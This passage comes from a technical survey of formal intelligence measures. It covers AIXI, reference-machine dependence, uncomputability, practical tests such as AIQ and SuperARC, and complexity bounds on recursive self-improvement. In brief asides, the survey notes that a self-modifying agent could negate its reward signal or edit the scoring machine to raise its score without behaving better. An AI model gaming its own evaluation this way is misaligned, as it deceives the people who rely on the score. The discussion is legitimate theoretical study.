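An agent that follows $\pi$ sees the same things under $\nu$ as under $\xi$, so its observations never change $\nu$'s share of the weight, which stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Deviating earns no reward in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its expected reward is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. AIXI will therefore keep following $\pi$ as long as $\pi$'s expected future reward is above $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, AIXI will keep following even a policy whose expected future reward is only 2% of the maximum.

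Leike and Hutter give the example of predicting a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess. If $\pi$ gets only every third bit right, AIXI with this prior also gets only a third right, which is worse than random guessing. The threat of hell fails if AIXI considers only the next reward, because hell then has almost no effect on the reward it maximizes.

The construction has precise consequences for the scores:

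- Fix the machine used for scoring. There is another machine such that AIXI, built on that one, scores within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest score any policy can get. A computable policy can come close to the lowest score by storing the worst policy's first few thousand actions in a table, since discounting makes later rewards negligible. The hostile prior then makes AIXI imitate it.
- Fix AIXI instead. There is a scoring machine on which it gets at most $\varepsilon$ while the best policy gets at least $1-\varepsilon$. This machine puts nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever.
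- For any computable policy, there is a scoring machine on which it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. Even "do nothing" qualifies. The maximum may itself be low on that machine, so the policy need not earn much.

AIXI still gets the highest score when the score uses AIXI's own machine. The results prove only that such machines exist, and an ordinary programming language may not be one.

Hibbard wondered whether some machine would give all agents nearly the same score without his restriction to finite tables. Leike and Hutter found one for agents that care only about their first $m$ steps. With two possible actions, the machine reads $m$ extra bits at the start of each program and switches the agent's action at step $k$ to the other one if the $k$th bit is 1. All settings of these bits have equal weight, so the environment in effect receives random actions whatever the agent does,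 and every policy is optimal.

Leike and Hutter attribute AIXI's trouble to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting reward early, so it relies on its prior. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent explores more, and on any machine its average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero in every computable environment. But this shortfall is measured against the best value achievable from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent can meet the criterion by walking into a trap where there is little left to gain. BayesExp also takes exploratory actions that it expects to greatly reduce its reward.

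### Looking for a natural machine

Both of Leike and Hutter's machines look contrived, so an obvious fix is to allow only natural ones. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller (2010) tried to make this idea precise by averaging over all universal machines, hoping that contrived ones would get little weight. His method resembles a random walk between machines in which steps that need a longer compiler are less likely, and each machine's weight would be the share of time the walk spends on it. Leike and Hutter report that the attempt fails because no stable set of shares exists.

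Averaging over all universal machines with hand-chosen weights still amounts to choosing one machine, because a weighted mixture of their priors is itself the prior of some universal machine, as Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*.

Another proposal is to require short compilers to and from a standard machine. If $m$ is large, this would exclude the machine that makes all policies equal, because simulating the standard machine on it takes $m$ extra bits. The requirement does much less against the hostile prior. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, simulating the standard machine takes only 7 extra bits. The compiler in the other direction needs little more than a description of the standard machine and of the policy $\pi$, and the description of $\pi$ is very short if the policy is "do nothing". Leike and Hutter object that the standard machine would still have to be chosen.

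Hibbard proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language, with a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum prevents a few very short programs from dominating the score. The maximum leaves only finitely many environments, so the weights no longer have to shrink as programs get longer. He also wanted actions and observations to be numbers, because short programs that do arithmetic tend to respond smoothly, much as the physical world does. His approach makes the score harder to rig, but it deliberately and openly favours environments like ours. The AIQ test, a practical approximation of Υ, must also use one particular language.

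### Symmetry between reward and punishment

In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) let rewards run from −1 to 1 and require the machine to be symmetric between reward and punishment. A machine is symmetric if, under it, every environment has the same complexity as its mirror image, in which each reward $r$ becomes $-r$.

On a symmetric machine, an agent that always pulls the left lever earns 1 in an environment that rewards this and −1 in the equally weighted mirror image, so the two cancel. Alexander and Hutter prove that every agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0 on such a machine. An agent that does nothing therefore cannot come close to a high maximum score.

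An agent's mirror image treats each reward as a punishment of the same size and vice versa, and its score is the original's with the sign reversed. A self-modifying agent could therefore turn a score of 0.3 into −0.3 by adding one line of code that negates its reward signal. Alexander and Hutter consider the absolute value of the score an equally valid measure. It reflects how well an agent can push rewards to either extreme, so such a rewrite would not change it.

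Requiring symmetry still does not determine a single machine. Alexander and Hutter show that any universal machine can be made symmetric by starting every program with a keyword, POS or NEG, that determines whether the rewards are reversed. Doing this to one of Hibbard's rigged machines splits the favoured environment's weight between that environment and its mirror image. Suppose the favoured environment gives a reward of 0.01 at the start and then 0.99 if the agent pulls the left lever. An agent can tell which version it is in from the sign of the first reward. The best policy is to pull the left lever if that reward is positive and the right lever if it is negative. The opposite policy gets a strongly negative score, even though the preference for left is as arbitrary as before.

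A similar construction makes a machine indifferent to how the actions are labelled, which would remove this preference. The machine could still favour agents that repeat their last action over agents that alternate, because neither pattern depends on the labels.

### Weak hypotheses instead of short ones

Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, attributes the problem to the interpreter through which an agent's program interacts with the world. The program's performance depends on the interpreter, so the program has no objective performance of its own. He proposes describing the agent as part of the world and choosing the *weakest* hypothesis that fits the data rather than the shortest.

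*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) builds its definitions from sets. A fact is the set of states of the world in which it is true. A *vocabulary* is a finite collection of facts, and a statement is any group of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true at once. The weakness of a statement is the number of statements that contain it, including itself. A policy is a statement that limits what the agent may do, and it is correct for a task if it allows all the correct outputs and no others.

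A longer statement can be weaker than a shorter one. If a fact is incompatible with every other fact in the vocabulary, the statement consisting of that fact alone has a weakness of 1. A statement of two facts has a weakness of 4 if exactly two other facts are compatible with it and with each other, because one can add neither, only the first, only the second, or both.

*Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) argues in a proposition that, among policies that fit the examples so far, the weakest is the most likely to remain correct. A policy's extension is the set of statements that contain it, and a weaker policy has a larger extension. Suppose there are ten statements the agent has not yet seen, and every subset of the ten is equally likely to be the additional correct outputs. A policy remains correct if its extension includes all of the additional outputs. The probability of this is $2^7/2^{10}$,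 or one in eight, if the extension includes seven of the ten statements, and one half if it includes nine.

*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) also cites Bennett's earlier experiments, in which choosing weak policies over simple ones improved the rate of generalisation by 110–500%. The experiments measured simplicity by the number of facts in a statement, so they do not compare weakness with Kolmogorov complexity.

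Weakness depends on the vocabulary much as complexity depends on the reference machine. Suppose two policies both fit the examples, and three statements contain the first while five contain the second. The rule picks the second. If two facts are added to the vocabulary that are compatible with the first policy but not with the second, the first policy's count can rise to nine while the second's stays at five. The rule then picks the first.

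Bennett claims optimality only for a fixed vocabulary. He also assumes that all tasks in that vocabulary are equally likely, because the environment does not favour any goal. But the result depends on what is given equal weight. Hibbard gave equal weight to tables and found that all agents score the same, while Bennett gives equal weight to tasks and finds that weak policies do best. If the vocabulary included every possible fact, a single fact could express any policy, so length could not distinguish between policies. Bennett takes this to show that complexity is an artefact of description, but he accepts that any system we can build has a finite vocabulary. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) notes that a finite set of representations can be arranged so that weak constraints take simple forms, in which case weakness and simplicity agree.

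### Comparing a program with its successor

A tester can still use Υ to rank two versions of a program on a machine declared in advance. Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the machine could be useful. For example, a tester interested in chess could choose a machine on which chess environments have short programs. Adding a chess engine could then raise an agent's score substantially.

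The reference machine has to be declared before an agent is compared with its successor. Otherwise, if the successor does better in even one environment, Hibbard's construction provides a machine on which it scores higher overall. The agent also has to be unable to edit the machine, because an agent that can edit it can raise its own score without changing its behaviour.

A rewrite that does at least as well in every environment cannot lower the score on any machine, because no weight is negative. However, Leike and Hutter prove that over all computable environments, such a rewrite can only tie. If the old and new versions would ever act differently, some computable environment leads the agent to the first situation where they would, then gives maximum reward forever if the agent takes the old version's action and nothing otherwise. The new version does worse in that environment, so the only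 rewrites that do at least as well everywhere are those that leave the agent's value unchanged everywhere, such as one that makes the program faster without affecting its choices.

An agent can improve its score on every machine only if the class of environments is narrower. In the earlier two-lever example, suppose an agent always pulls the left lever. It scores 1 if the left lever gives the reward and 0 if the right one does. A successor that starts with the left lever and switches after a missing reward scores 1 in the first environment and ½ in the second. If the class contains only these two environments, the successor scores higher overall for any positive weights. This would no longer hold for all weights if the class included an environment that punishes switching, so the tester has to justify leaving it out. Limiting the class to simple environments is not enough to exclude Leike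 and Hutter's counterexamples, because they have only finitely many states.

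## Why the scores cannot be computed, and what is measured instead

A tester can't calculate Υ even after declaring a reference machine. The weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute, and the values depend on environments whose programs may never finish. Practical tests replace these quantities with computable ones, and each replacement changes what the score measures.

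### No program can compute K

Suppose that some program could compute $K(x)$ for every string $x$. A programmer could then write a second program that goes through all strings in order of length, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one that needs at least $n$ bits. Such a string always exists, because there are fewer than $2^n$ programs shorter than $n$ bits. The search program consists of a fixed part, $c$ bits long, and the number $n$, which takes about $2\log_2 n$ bits to write in self-delimiting form. The search program is itself a program for the string $x$ that it prints, so

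$$n \le K(x) \le 2\log_2 n + c.$$

This is false for large $n$. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and $n$ is a million, the search program has about 10,040 bits, but it prints a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. So no program can compute $K$. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, presents a version of this proof that he and Michael Norrish verified with HOL4, software that checks every logical step.

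A computer can still approximate $K(x)$ from above by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed $x$ so far. This length never increases and eventually reaches $K(x)$, but nobody can tell when.

### Other obstacles to computing Υ

Even with a complete list of complexities, the tester could not simply add up the score. The sum has infinitely many terms, but this is the smallest problem, because finitely many environments account for nearly all of the score.

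A more serious problem is that the tester has to run each environment's program to find out what reward it sends. The program may compute forever without sending the next reward, and because the halting problem is undecidable, there is no general way to tell whether it will. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, add that in practice nobody can know whether a program will keep its total reward below the cap of 1.

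The rewards may also arrive very late. If an agent has collected 0.3 after a million rounds, its total may stay there, or the environment may give it the other 0.7 in round two million. Discounting would solve this, because with a factor of 0.95, all rewards after round 200 combined are worth less than 0.004% of the maximum, so the tester could stop there. The cap on total reward gives no such stopping point. In a random environment, the value is also an average over possible histories. If the environment can respond in ten ways each round, there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences of responses after 20 rounds.

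A computer can approach the score of a computable policy from below if the class includes environments that may stop responding and the tester withholds any reward above the cap. Each finished computation then adds to a running total that never falls. Comparing a program with its successor would require tracking two such totals. Because they rise at different speeds, the lead can switch between them, and no general method can tell when the last switch has happened.

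### Degrees of uncomputability

The *arithmetical hierarchy* ranks quantities by how far they are from being computable. Its lowest level, $\Delta_1$, contains what an ordinary program can compute. The next, $\Delta_2$, contains the limit-computable quantities, for which a program's guesses converge on the right answer without any signal that they have reached it. Equivalently, these are the quantities a program could compute outright if it had a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly answers every question about whether an ordinary program halts. $\Delta_3$ requires an oracle for the halting problem of machines that already have a halting oracle, and $\Delta_4$ requires an oracle one level above that.

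In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) place prediction and action on this ladder. They assume finitely many actions and observations, rewards between 0 and 1, and a discount function that has a finite sum and whose values a program can approach from below. Their environments may stop responding. A policy is near-optimal if its value is always within some fixed $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable.

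| Task | Level at most | Proven difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Universal prior of a string | Approachable from below | Not computable |
| Solomonoff prediction of the next symbol | $\Delta_2$ | Not approachable from one side only |
| Optimal policy in a known computable environment that never stops | $\Delta_2$ | None given |
| Near-optimal policy in the same environment | $\Delta_1$ | – |
| AIXI | $\Delta_3$ | Not computable on any reference machine |
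| Near-optimal AIXI | $\Delta_2$ | As hard as the halting problem on at least one machine |
| AIXI, older definition of value | $\Delta_4$ | Not limit-computable on at least one machine |
| Near-optimal AIXI, older definition | $\Delta_3$ | Not limit-computable on at least one machine |

The results for a known environment also require a computable discount function.

Solomonoff's predictor can't be computable. If it were, a program could compute the probability that the predictor gives to a 1 as the next bit, then output 0 if that probability is above one half and 1 otherwise. The predictor would give each bit of this output a probability of at most one half, so it would give the first $t$ bits together at most $2^{-t}$. But the output would be a computable sequence, and the universal prior gives the first $t$ bits of any computable sequence at least some positive probability that doesn't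 depend on $t$. If that probability were $2^{-100}$, the two bounds would contradict each other by the 101st bit.

The proof for AIXI uses a similar opponent. Suppose AIXI's policy is computable. Then so is an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and gives the maximum reward forever once the agent does anything else. AIXI gives this environment some initial weight $w$. As AIXI follows its policy and gets no reward, the reward it expects from continuing eventually falls below $w$. But the expected reward from doing something else is at least $w$, so AIXI has failed to choose the best action, which contradicts its definition.

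AIXI is harder to approximate than Solomonoff prediction because of ties between actions. A program can produce ever better estimates of each action's value, but if two actions have exactly the same value, their estimates may keep changing order forever, so that the program never settles on an action. A near-optimal agent can round the values and ignore differences within a small margin $\varepsilon$, which makes its policy limit-computable. Leike and Hutter note that $\varepsilon$ can even shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate.

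The older definition of AIXI's value adds another level of difficulty because it counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this can also lead to bad choices. Suppose an agent must choose between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1, after which the environment stops. The right lever gives a reward of 0.01, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent using the older definition pulls the right lever. The newer definition counts every reward received, so an agent using it pulls the left one.

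Leike and Hutter state in their abstract that AIXI is not limit-computable. They prove this only for the older definition, on a machine built for the proof. Under the newer definition, they prove that AIXI is in $\Delta_3$ and that on one machine it is at least as hard as the halting problem. A limit-computable agent could satisfy both conditions, so these results don't settle whether AIXI is limit-computable under the newer definition.

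They also argue that an ideal agent must be limit-computable to be useful as a guide to practical work. This is a modest requirement, since it sets no bound on how long a policy's guesses take to become good. In their hard machine, one lever gives a reward of ½ forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if a certain program halts, and otherwise the environment stops. Anyone who could compute a policy within 1/9 of optimal on that machine could solve the halting problem.

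### Charging programs for their running time

Leonid Levin made complexity computable by charging a program for the time it takes. His measure is

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \bigl(|p| + \log_2 t(p)\bigr),$$

where $p$ ranges over the programs that print $x$ and $t(p)$ is the number of steps $p$ takes. Each doubling of the running time costs one bit. A 100-bit program that runs for about a million steps therefore costs 120 bits, the same as a 110-bit program that runs for about a thousand.

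$Kt$ can be computed by searching through programs, but the search is slow. A program that contains $x$ and prints it gives an upper limit on $Kt$, equal to its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. Any program with a lower total must be shorter than this limit and finish within a known number of steps, so there are finitely many candidates, each with a limited running time. Finding a program with a total of 40 bits takes on the order of $2^{40}$ steps, about a trillion, and each further bit doubles the work. At 100 bits, a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would need some 40,000 years.

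Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* applies the same idea to prediction. In a simple variant, a program's weight is $2^{-|p|}/t(p)$. The total weight is then computable to any desired accuracy, because after $T$ steps each program still running can contribute at most $2^{-|p|}/T$, and all of them together at most $1/T$.

A version of Υ with these weights would still cover every computable environment, but it would give much less weight to those with short rules and long computations. An environment that needs $2^{30}$ steps to compute its responses would get a 30-bit penalty, which divides its weight by about a billion. The score would also depend on the reference machine in a new way, since some machines run the same computation much faster than others. The penalty applies only to environments, so a slow agent would keep its score.

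A simpler method is to set a fixed time limit and count only programs that finish within it. This makes complexity computable too, but some highly regular strings will look random. For example, a program can run every program shorter than $n$ bits for the permitted time and then print the first $n$-bit string that none of them printed. This string can be described in about $2\log_2 n$ bits plus a constant, but its time-limited complexity is at least $n$. For a million-bit string, the two measures could differ by a factor of nearly a hundred even if the constant were 10,000 bits. An agent tested with this limit gets no credit for finding regularities that take longer to compute.

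### The C-test and the anytime test

In 1998, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used a variant of Levin's measure to design the *C-test*. The test-taker gives the next item in series such as a, d, g, j, where each letter is three places after the one before and the answer is m. The calculated complexity of a series sets its difficulty. The test leaves out series with a rival explanation of similar complexity, which avoids disputes like the one over 2, 4, 6, 8.

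The designers kept these calculations manageable by using a very small reference machine. It has three registers, each holding one symbol, and an alphabet that wraps around from the last letter to the first. Even so, Legg and Veness report that computing the complexity of a 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion programs. The C-test therefore can't include much harder series without giving up its exact difficulty scale.

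Catt describes the C-test as a passive version of Legg and Hutter's measure. The person or program taking it never acts on an environment, so it doesn't test exploration. A solver tuned to the test, which searches the same small language for the shortest matching program, could also do very well without being able to do anything else.

Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive test in 2010, intended for people, animals and machines. They called it an *anytime* test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still have a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. The test begins with very simple environments and little time in each, and the time allowed grows as it goes on. Each new environment is more complex if the agent did well in the last one and simpler if it did badly. An environment's complexity depends on its slowest response time as well as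 the length of its program, so a slow environment counts as complex even if its program is short.

The rewards run from −1 to 1, and the environments are balanced so that random actions earn 0 on average. The agent must also always be able to affect its future rewards. This rules out environments like Leike and Hutter's "hell", where one wrong action ends all reward. Excluding them makes the scores less sensitive to a machine chosen to distort them, but it also means the test doesn't measure whether an agent avoids irreversible mistakes. A self-modifying agent could make such a mistake by damaging its own program.

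The agent has limited real time in each environment, so a faster program has more chances to learn. A rewrite that only makes the program faster can therefore raise its test result without changing Υ. Adapting the difficulty also moves strong agents to complex environments more quickly than random sampling would. But the test can only use environments whose complexity someone has calculated.

In 2011, a group that included Hernández-Orallo and Dowe tested people and software with a much simpler set of environments. According to Legg and Veness, these had three, six or nine states with random connections between them, and reward and punishment moved along a fixed random path. The group estimated complexity with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. People did no better than basic Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each state. Legg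 and Veness suspect that the environments' random structure suited the algorithm better than it suited people. They also object that the environments no longer come from a universal machine, so the test loses the universality that motivated it.

### AIQ: random programs as environments

Legg and Veness's own test, the *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient* or AIQ, avoids calculating complexity at all. It generates programs at random and uses each one as an environment. A program that is one bit longer is half as likely to come up, so the weighting happens automatically, and the score is just the average of the results:

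$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi) = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}.$$

Here $p_1, \ldots, p_N$ are the sampled programs and $\hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}$ is the reward the agent collects in a single trial with program $p_i$. All the programs that produce an environment contribute to that environment's weight, whereas in Υ only the shortest one does.

The programs are written in BF, a minimal language with eight one-character instructions for moving along a tape, changing the number in a cell, reading input, writing output and controlling loops. Legg and Veness chose it mainly because random sequences of its instructions are easy to turn into valid programs. They added a ninth instruction that writes a random symbol. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's latest and earlier actions from its input tape. The first symbol it writes is the reward, scaled to lie between −100 and 100, and the next is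 the observation.

If a program takes more than 1,000 steps in any cycle, the test discards it. About 90% of programs stay within the limit, partly because the test ends a cycle as soon as a program tries to write more output than needed. The test also removes pointless code, such as an instruction to move right followed by one to move left, and rejects programs that lack instructions for reading or writing. It uses trials of a fixed length and does not discount rewards.

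An extra bit at the start of each program determines whether its rewards change sign, like the POS and NEG keywords in Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machines. Because of this bit, an agent that acts at random has an expected score of 0. The test runs every sampled program with both values of the bit.

Legg and Veness compared six agents:

- *Random* chooses every action at random.
- *Freq* usually takes the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations.
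- *Q(0)* and *Q(λ)* are two forms of Q-learning. The second also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions.
- *HLQ(λ)* is similar, but adjusts its own learning rate.
- *MC-AIXI* is a computable approximation of AIXI that builds a model of the environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

They ran 10,000 samples for each test, except with MC-AIXI, which was too slow. With 100,000 cycles per trial and five symbols on the tape, the agents' scores rose in the order of this list. In shorter trials every learning agent scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model takes longer to learn, while the other agents kept their order. MC-AIXI consistently scored higher when it had more simulated futures to plan with. Letting it model longer stretches of history stopped helping at a depth of about eight, though the error bars were too wide to be sure.

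The results were similar with 2, 10 or 20 symbols, with reward and observation in reverse order, and with discounting. Raising the limit of 1,000 steps had no measurable effect. But these are small changes to one language, and Legg and Veness acknowledge that they tested only one reference machine. The scores also ranked the agents in the order Legg and Veness had expected, which is reassuring but means the test has mostly confirmed existing opinions about six simple agents.

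Since the test draws new programs each time, a developer can't prepare an agent by storing answers to a fixed list, but can still tune it to the kinds of environment that BF makes common. Legg and Veness point out that Lisp, a language built around lists, would likewise favour agents that handle lists well.

Sampling also misses rare environments. One with a probability of one in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing among 10,000 samples. To make better use of the sample, the test divides programs into groups, by length and other features, and draws more from the groups where results vary most. For HLQ(λ), this reduced the share of programs with ten symbols or fewer from almost 40% to 20% and shifted sampling towards those with 20 to 40 symbols. Legg and Veness examined some of the environments and found that those with fewer than five symbols were uninteresting and many with about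 30 seemed incomprehensible. But length is only a rough guide to complexity, because the test does not determine whether a shorter program would produce the same environment.

AIQ can compare a program with its successor more precisely by testing both versions on the same sample. Suppose each version's score has a standard error of 0.4 points. With separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 0.57, so an improvement of 0.5 points could not be distinguished from noise. If the versions share a sample and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.18, and the same improvement is clearly detectable. Legg and Veness recommend this method to designers deciding whether to accept a new version of an agent.

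### SuperARC: scoring models by compression

The same theory underlies a recent test for large language models. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) argues that a system understands a sequence to the extent that it can compress it into a short program and predict how it continues. The test estimates complexity with two methods that Hector Zenil, a co-author, had earlier helped develop. The Coding Theorem Method (CTM) runs a very large number of small programs and counts how often each short string appears, because strings with short programs appear more often. The Block Decomposition Method (BDM) extends this to longer strings by cutting them into pieces.

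The main test asks a model for a formula that reproduces a short binary sequence. It sorts the correct answers into three types. A *print* answer just copies the sequence, an *ordinal* answer lists the positions of the 1s, and the remaining correct answers count as genuine formulas. With $\rho_1$, $\rho_2$ and $\rho_3$ as the shares of genuine, ordinal and print answers, the score is

$$\varphi = \delta_1\rho_1 + \frac{\delta_2\rho_2}{10} + \frac{\delta_3\rho_3}{100}.$$

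Each $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how simple the formulas are compared with the sequences, according to BDM.

GPT-4.5 scored highest of the 28 language models, at 0.042, and all its answers were ordinal. Six models copied every sequence and scored 0.007 or 0.008. Fifteen, including the more recent GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave no correct answers and scored 0. Only Claude 3.5 and Llama 4 Scout produced genuine formulas, for 6% and 1% of the sequences respectively. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that the models copy patterns instead of abstracting from them, and that newer versions often do worse.

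Any of these models should be able to copy a short binary sequence, so the scores of zero may have more to do with how the models interpreted the request for a formula, or how the test processed their answers, than with their ability. A model that tries to find a real formula and fails also scores lower than one that doesn't try. On ARC, by contrast, newer models have improved greatly.

The score depends heavily on the weights the designers chose (1, 1/10 and 1/100) and much less on the compression term, $\delta$. If a formula is exactly as complex as its sequence, $\delta$ is 0.76, so perfect compression can add less than a third to the score. Claude 3.5 was wrong on 80% of the sequences and Claude 3.7 on only 19%, but both scored 0.033 because the older model's few genuine formulas were weighted so heavily. The penalty for copying also fits poorly with the underlying theory, since copying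 may be the shortest description of a sequence that is short or has no pattern.

CTM/BDM gets a perfect score of 1, but Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say this is by design. The same methods provide the measure of complexity, so the result is not independent evidence that CTM/BDM is more intelligent than the models. The table of results gives AIXI the same perfect score, although nobody can run AIXI.

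The models did much better when the test included sequences of ordinary integers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to memorised sequences and formulas from the training data, and they use only binary sequences for the main ranking. That is plausible, but models may also find patterns more easily in integers than in bits. The scores remained stable when the researchers repeatedly resampled their 100 binary sequences, which suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on a few unusual items. Resampling doesn't test whether the ranking depends on the wording of the request or the choice of weights.

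Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues rely on increasing complexity to keep the test difficult for models trained to pass it. A developer could still train a model on the output of small programs like those CTM uses, and CTM/BDM's perfect score suggests that this might work well. The test also leaves out most of the range of Υ because it has no actions or rewards. Its designers accept that a system could excel at it while lacking common sense or goal-directed behaviour.

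## How much information a program can gain by rewriting itself

When a program rewrites itself without outside help, its Kolmogorov complexity can grow only slowly. This can be proved with a short argument, even though no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. The slow growth limits how many problems the program can master without exception, but it leaves far more room for improvement than some writers have supposed in concluding that such a program cannot become more intelligent.

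### Mahoney's model

In June 2008, the computer scientist Matt Mahoney asked an online discussion group whether anyone had a model of *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), in which a program makes a better program, which makes a better one still. *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008) excluded genetic algorithms, in which programs change at random and an outside test selects the survivors. It also excluded simulations that tell the agents how to improve. In a later message, he explained that the parent must have "sole authority" to judge its children.

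The parent therefore needs a test it can apply to a child more intelligent than itself. Mahoney considered problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A parent and its modified copy could compete to solve one, with only the winner surviving. He saw several difficulties. If the test is a game like chess, the programs may eventually solve it completely, after which they can't improve. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. A type of problem that is hard in general also includes many easy cases, so choosing hard ones may take as much intelligence as solving them.

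In September, Mahoney announced a self-improving program he called "rather trivial" and a draft paper that defined the idea. Roman Yampolskiy describes the definition in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015). A *goal* is a function $G$ that assigns a score to every number. $P(t)$ is the number that program $P$ outputs within $t$ steps when given $t$ as input, or 0 if it has not finished by then. $P$ has the goal $G$ if extra time never lowers $G(P(t))$ and enough extra time always raises it. Roughly, $Q$ improves on $P$ if both have the goal and $Q$ scores higher in the same time. An *improving sequence* is an infinite series of programs, $P_1, P_2, P_3, \ldots$, each improving on the one before. $P_1$ is recursively self-improving if every program in the series outputs the next one when given the special input −1.

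A very simple program can satisfy this definition. Suppose the goal is to output as large a number as possible. The program $P_i$ outputs $t + i$, and on input −1 it prints a copy of itself with $i$ increased by one. Given enough time to finish, every successor scores one point higher than its parent.

Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, objected that "rewriting itself" is an illusion, because a change to a program's code can equally count as a change to its data. Mahoney agreed that his definitions did not distinguish RSI from an ordinary program with a goal. He suggested instead that RSI be identified by its using no outside information that was unavailable at the start. The program must start with its goal and a way to test whether its successors are making progress towards it. He therefore excluded machine learning, human education and evolution, but still counted the computer-aided design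 of faster computers, although engineers designing real computers learn a great deal from measurements.

### The logarithmic bound

Under this criterion, and without random bits, the program is a closed system. Anyone who has $P_1$ can run it to get $P_2$, run that to get $P_3$, and so on. To produce $P_n$, a programmer therefore needs only the shortest program for $P_1$, the number $n$, and a fixed loop that repeats the step the right number of times:

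$$K(P_n) \le K(P_1) + K(n) + c.$$

The constant $c$ is the length of the loop and depends on neither $P_1$ nor $n$. A number around a million takes 20 bits to write in binary, and an efficient code uses about 9 more to mark where it ends. A million rewrites can therefore add at most about 29 bits plus the constant, and a billion can add at most about 40 plus the constant. These limits hold even if the successors share no code with the original, and whether they get better or worse.

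The term $K(n)$ is easy to overlook. In June, Mahoney had argued against RSI on the grounds that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater complexity. Peter de Blanc replied with a counterexample, which McCabe (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, quotes and accepts. In the counterexample, a machine copies itself and adds one to the model number stored in the copy. Its descendants are all different, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so at some point a machine must produce one more complex than itself. The increase is tiny because the descendants differ only in a number.

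Later summaries of the bound leave out the complexity of the starting program, $K(P_1)$. Yampolskiy reports Mahoney's result as a proof that the complexity of $P_n$ is no greater than O(log *n*), which means at most some multiple of log *n* once $n$ is large. This is correct because $K(P_1)$ stays the same as $n$ grows, but it can give the impression that the millionth successor contains only a few dozen bits of information. A program that starts with a billion bits can keep all of them, because the logarithmic limit applies only to the information it gains.

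Yampolskiy concludes that recursive self-improvement (RSI) is possible in theory but that such a system could gain very little knowledge. Mahoney later wrote that he had shown RSI in a closed environment to be "impossible", which is hard to reconcile with his 2008 announcement of a program that does it. The bound limits how much information a successor can contain, so it rules out improvement only if improvement requires more information.

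### Why little new information does not mean little improvement

The argument that recursive self-improvement is impossible assumes that a more intelligent program must be more complex. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* responds to a version of this argument posted on Twitter. The assumption fails for many ordinary programs. A program that multiplies by looking up answers in a table of a million entries, some of them wrong, is much more complex than a correct routine for long multiplication. Replacing the table with the routine would make the program simpler and better.

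Assuming that the original is the shortest program that performs at its level does not repair the argument. Any better program must then be at least as long, because it also performs at that level, but it may be exactly as long, and the bound allows it to be a little longer. A program written by people is also very unlikely to be the shortest at its level, so successors that are both shorter and better probably exist.

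Yampolskiy offers a different proof. Suppose a program cannot solve a problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all, which is a contradiction. The proof relies on crediting the first program with everything its successors do, just as the value of a policy includes all the reward they collect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, mocks this kind of reasoning in *Complexity and Intelligence* as the view that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". Someone who tests the two programs separately may still find that the second does better.

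Yudkowsky accepts that a closed system cannot gain Kolmogorov complexity, apart from small terms that he ignores, but denies that this prevents the system from improving. In his example, a program simulates the evolution of $10^{44}$ organisms and prints the winner. The winner is no more complex than the rules of the contest, since those rules are enough to produce it, but it may be far more capable than the starting organisms. A few million random changes to the organisms would instead raise their complexity sharply without making them any better.

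Programs can also become faster without becoming more complex. A program that learns Go by playing against itself can produce an expert player after enough games. If its random choices come from a fixed formula, one can compute the expert from the beginner and the number of games, so the two have almost the same complexity. But the expert can play well immediately, while the beginner must play those games first. Kolmogorov complexity does not reflect this difference because it does not count running time, which time-bounded complexity does count. A commenter on *Contra Anton* points out that a program could also find a provably faster program that makes the same inferences, and that most people would call this self-improvement.

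Finally, real systems are not closed. If a program receives data $d$ from outside, the bound becomes

$$K(P_n) \le K(P_1) + K(n) + K(d) + c,$$

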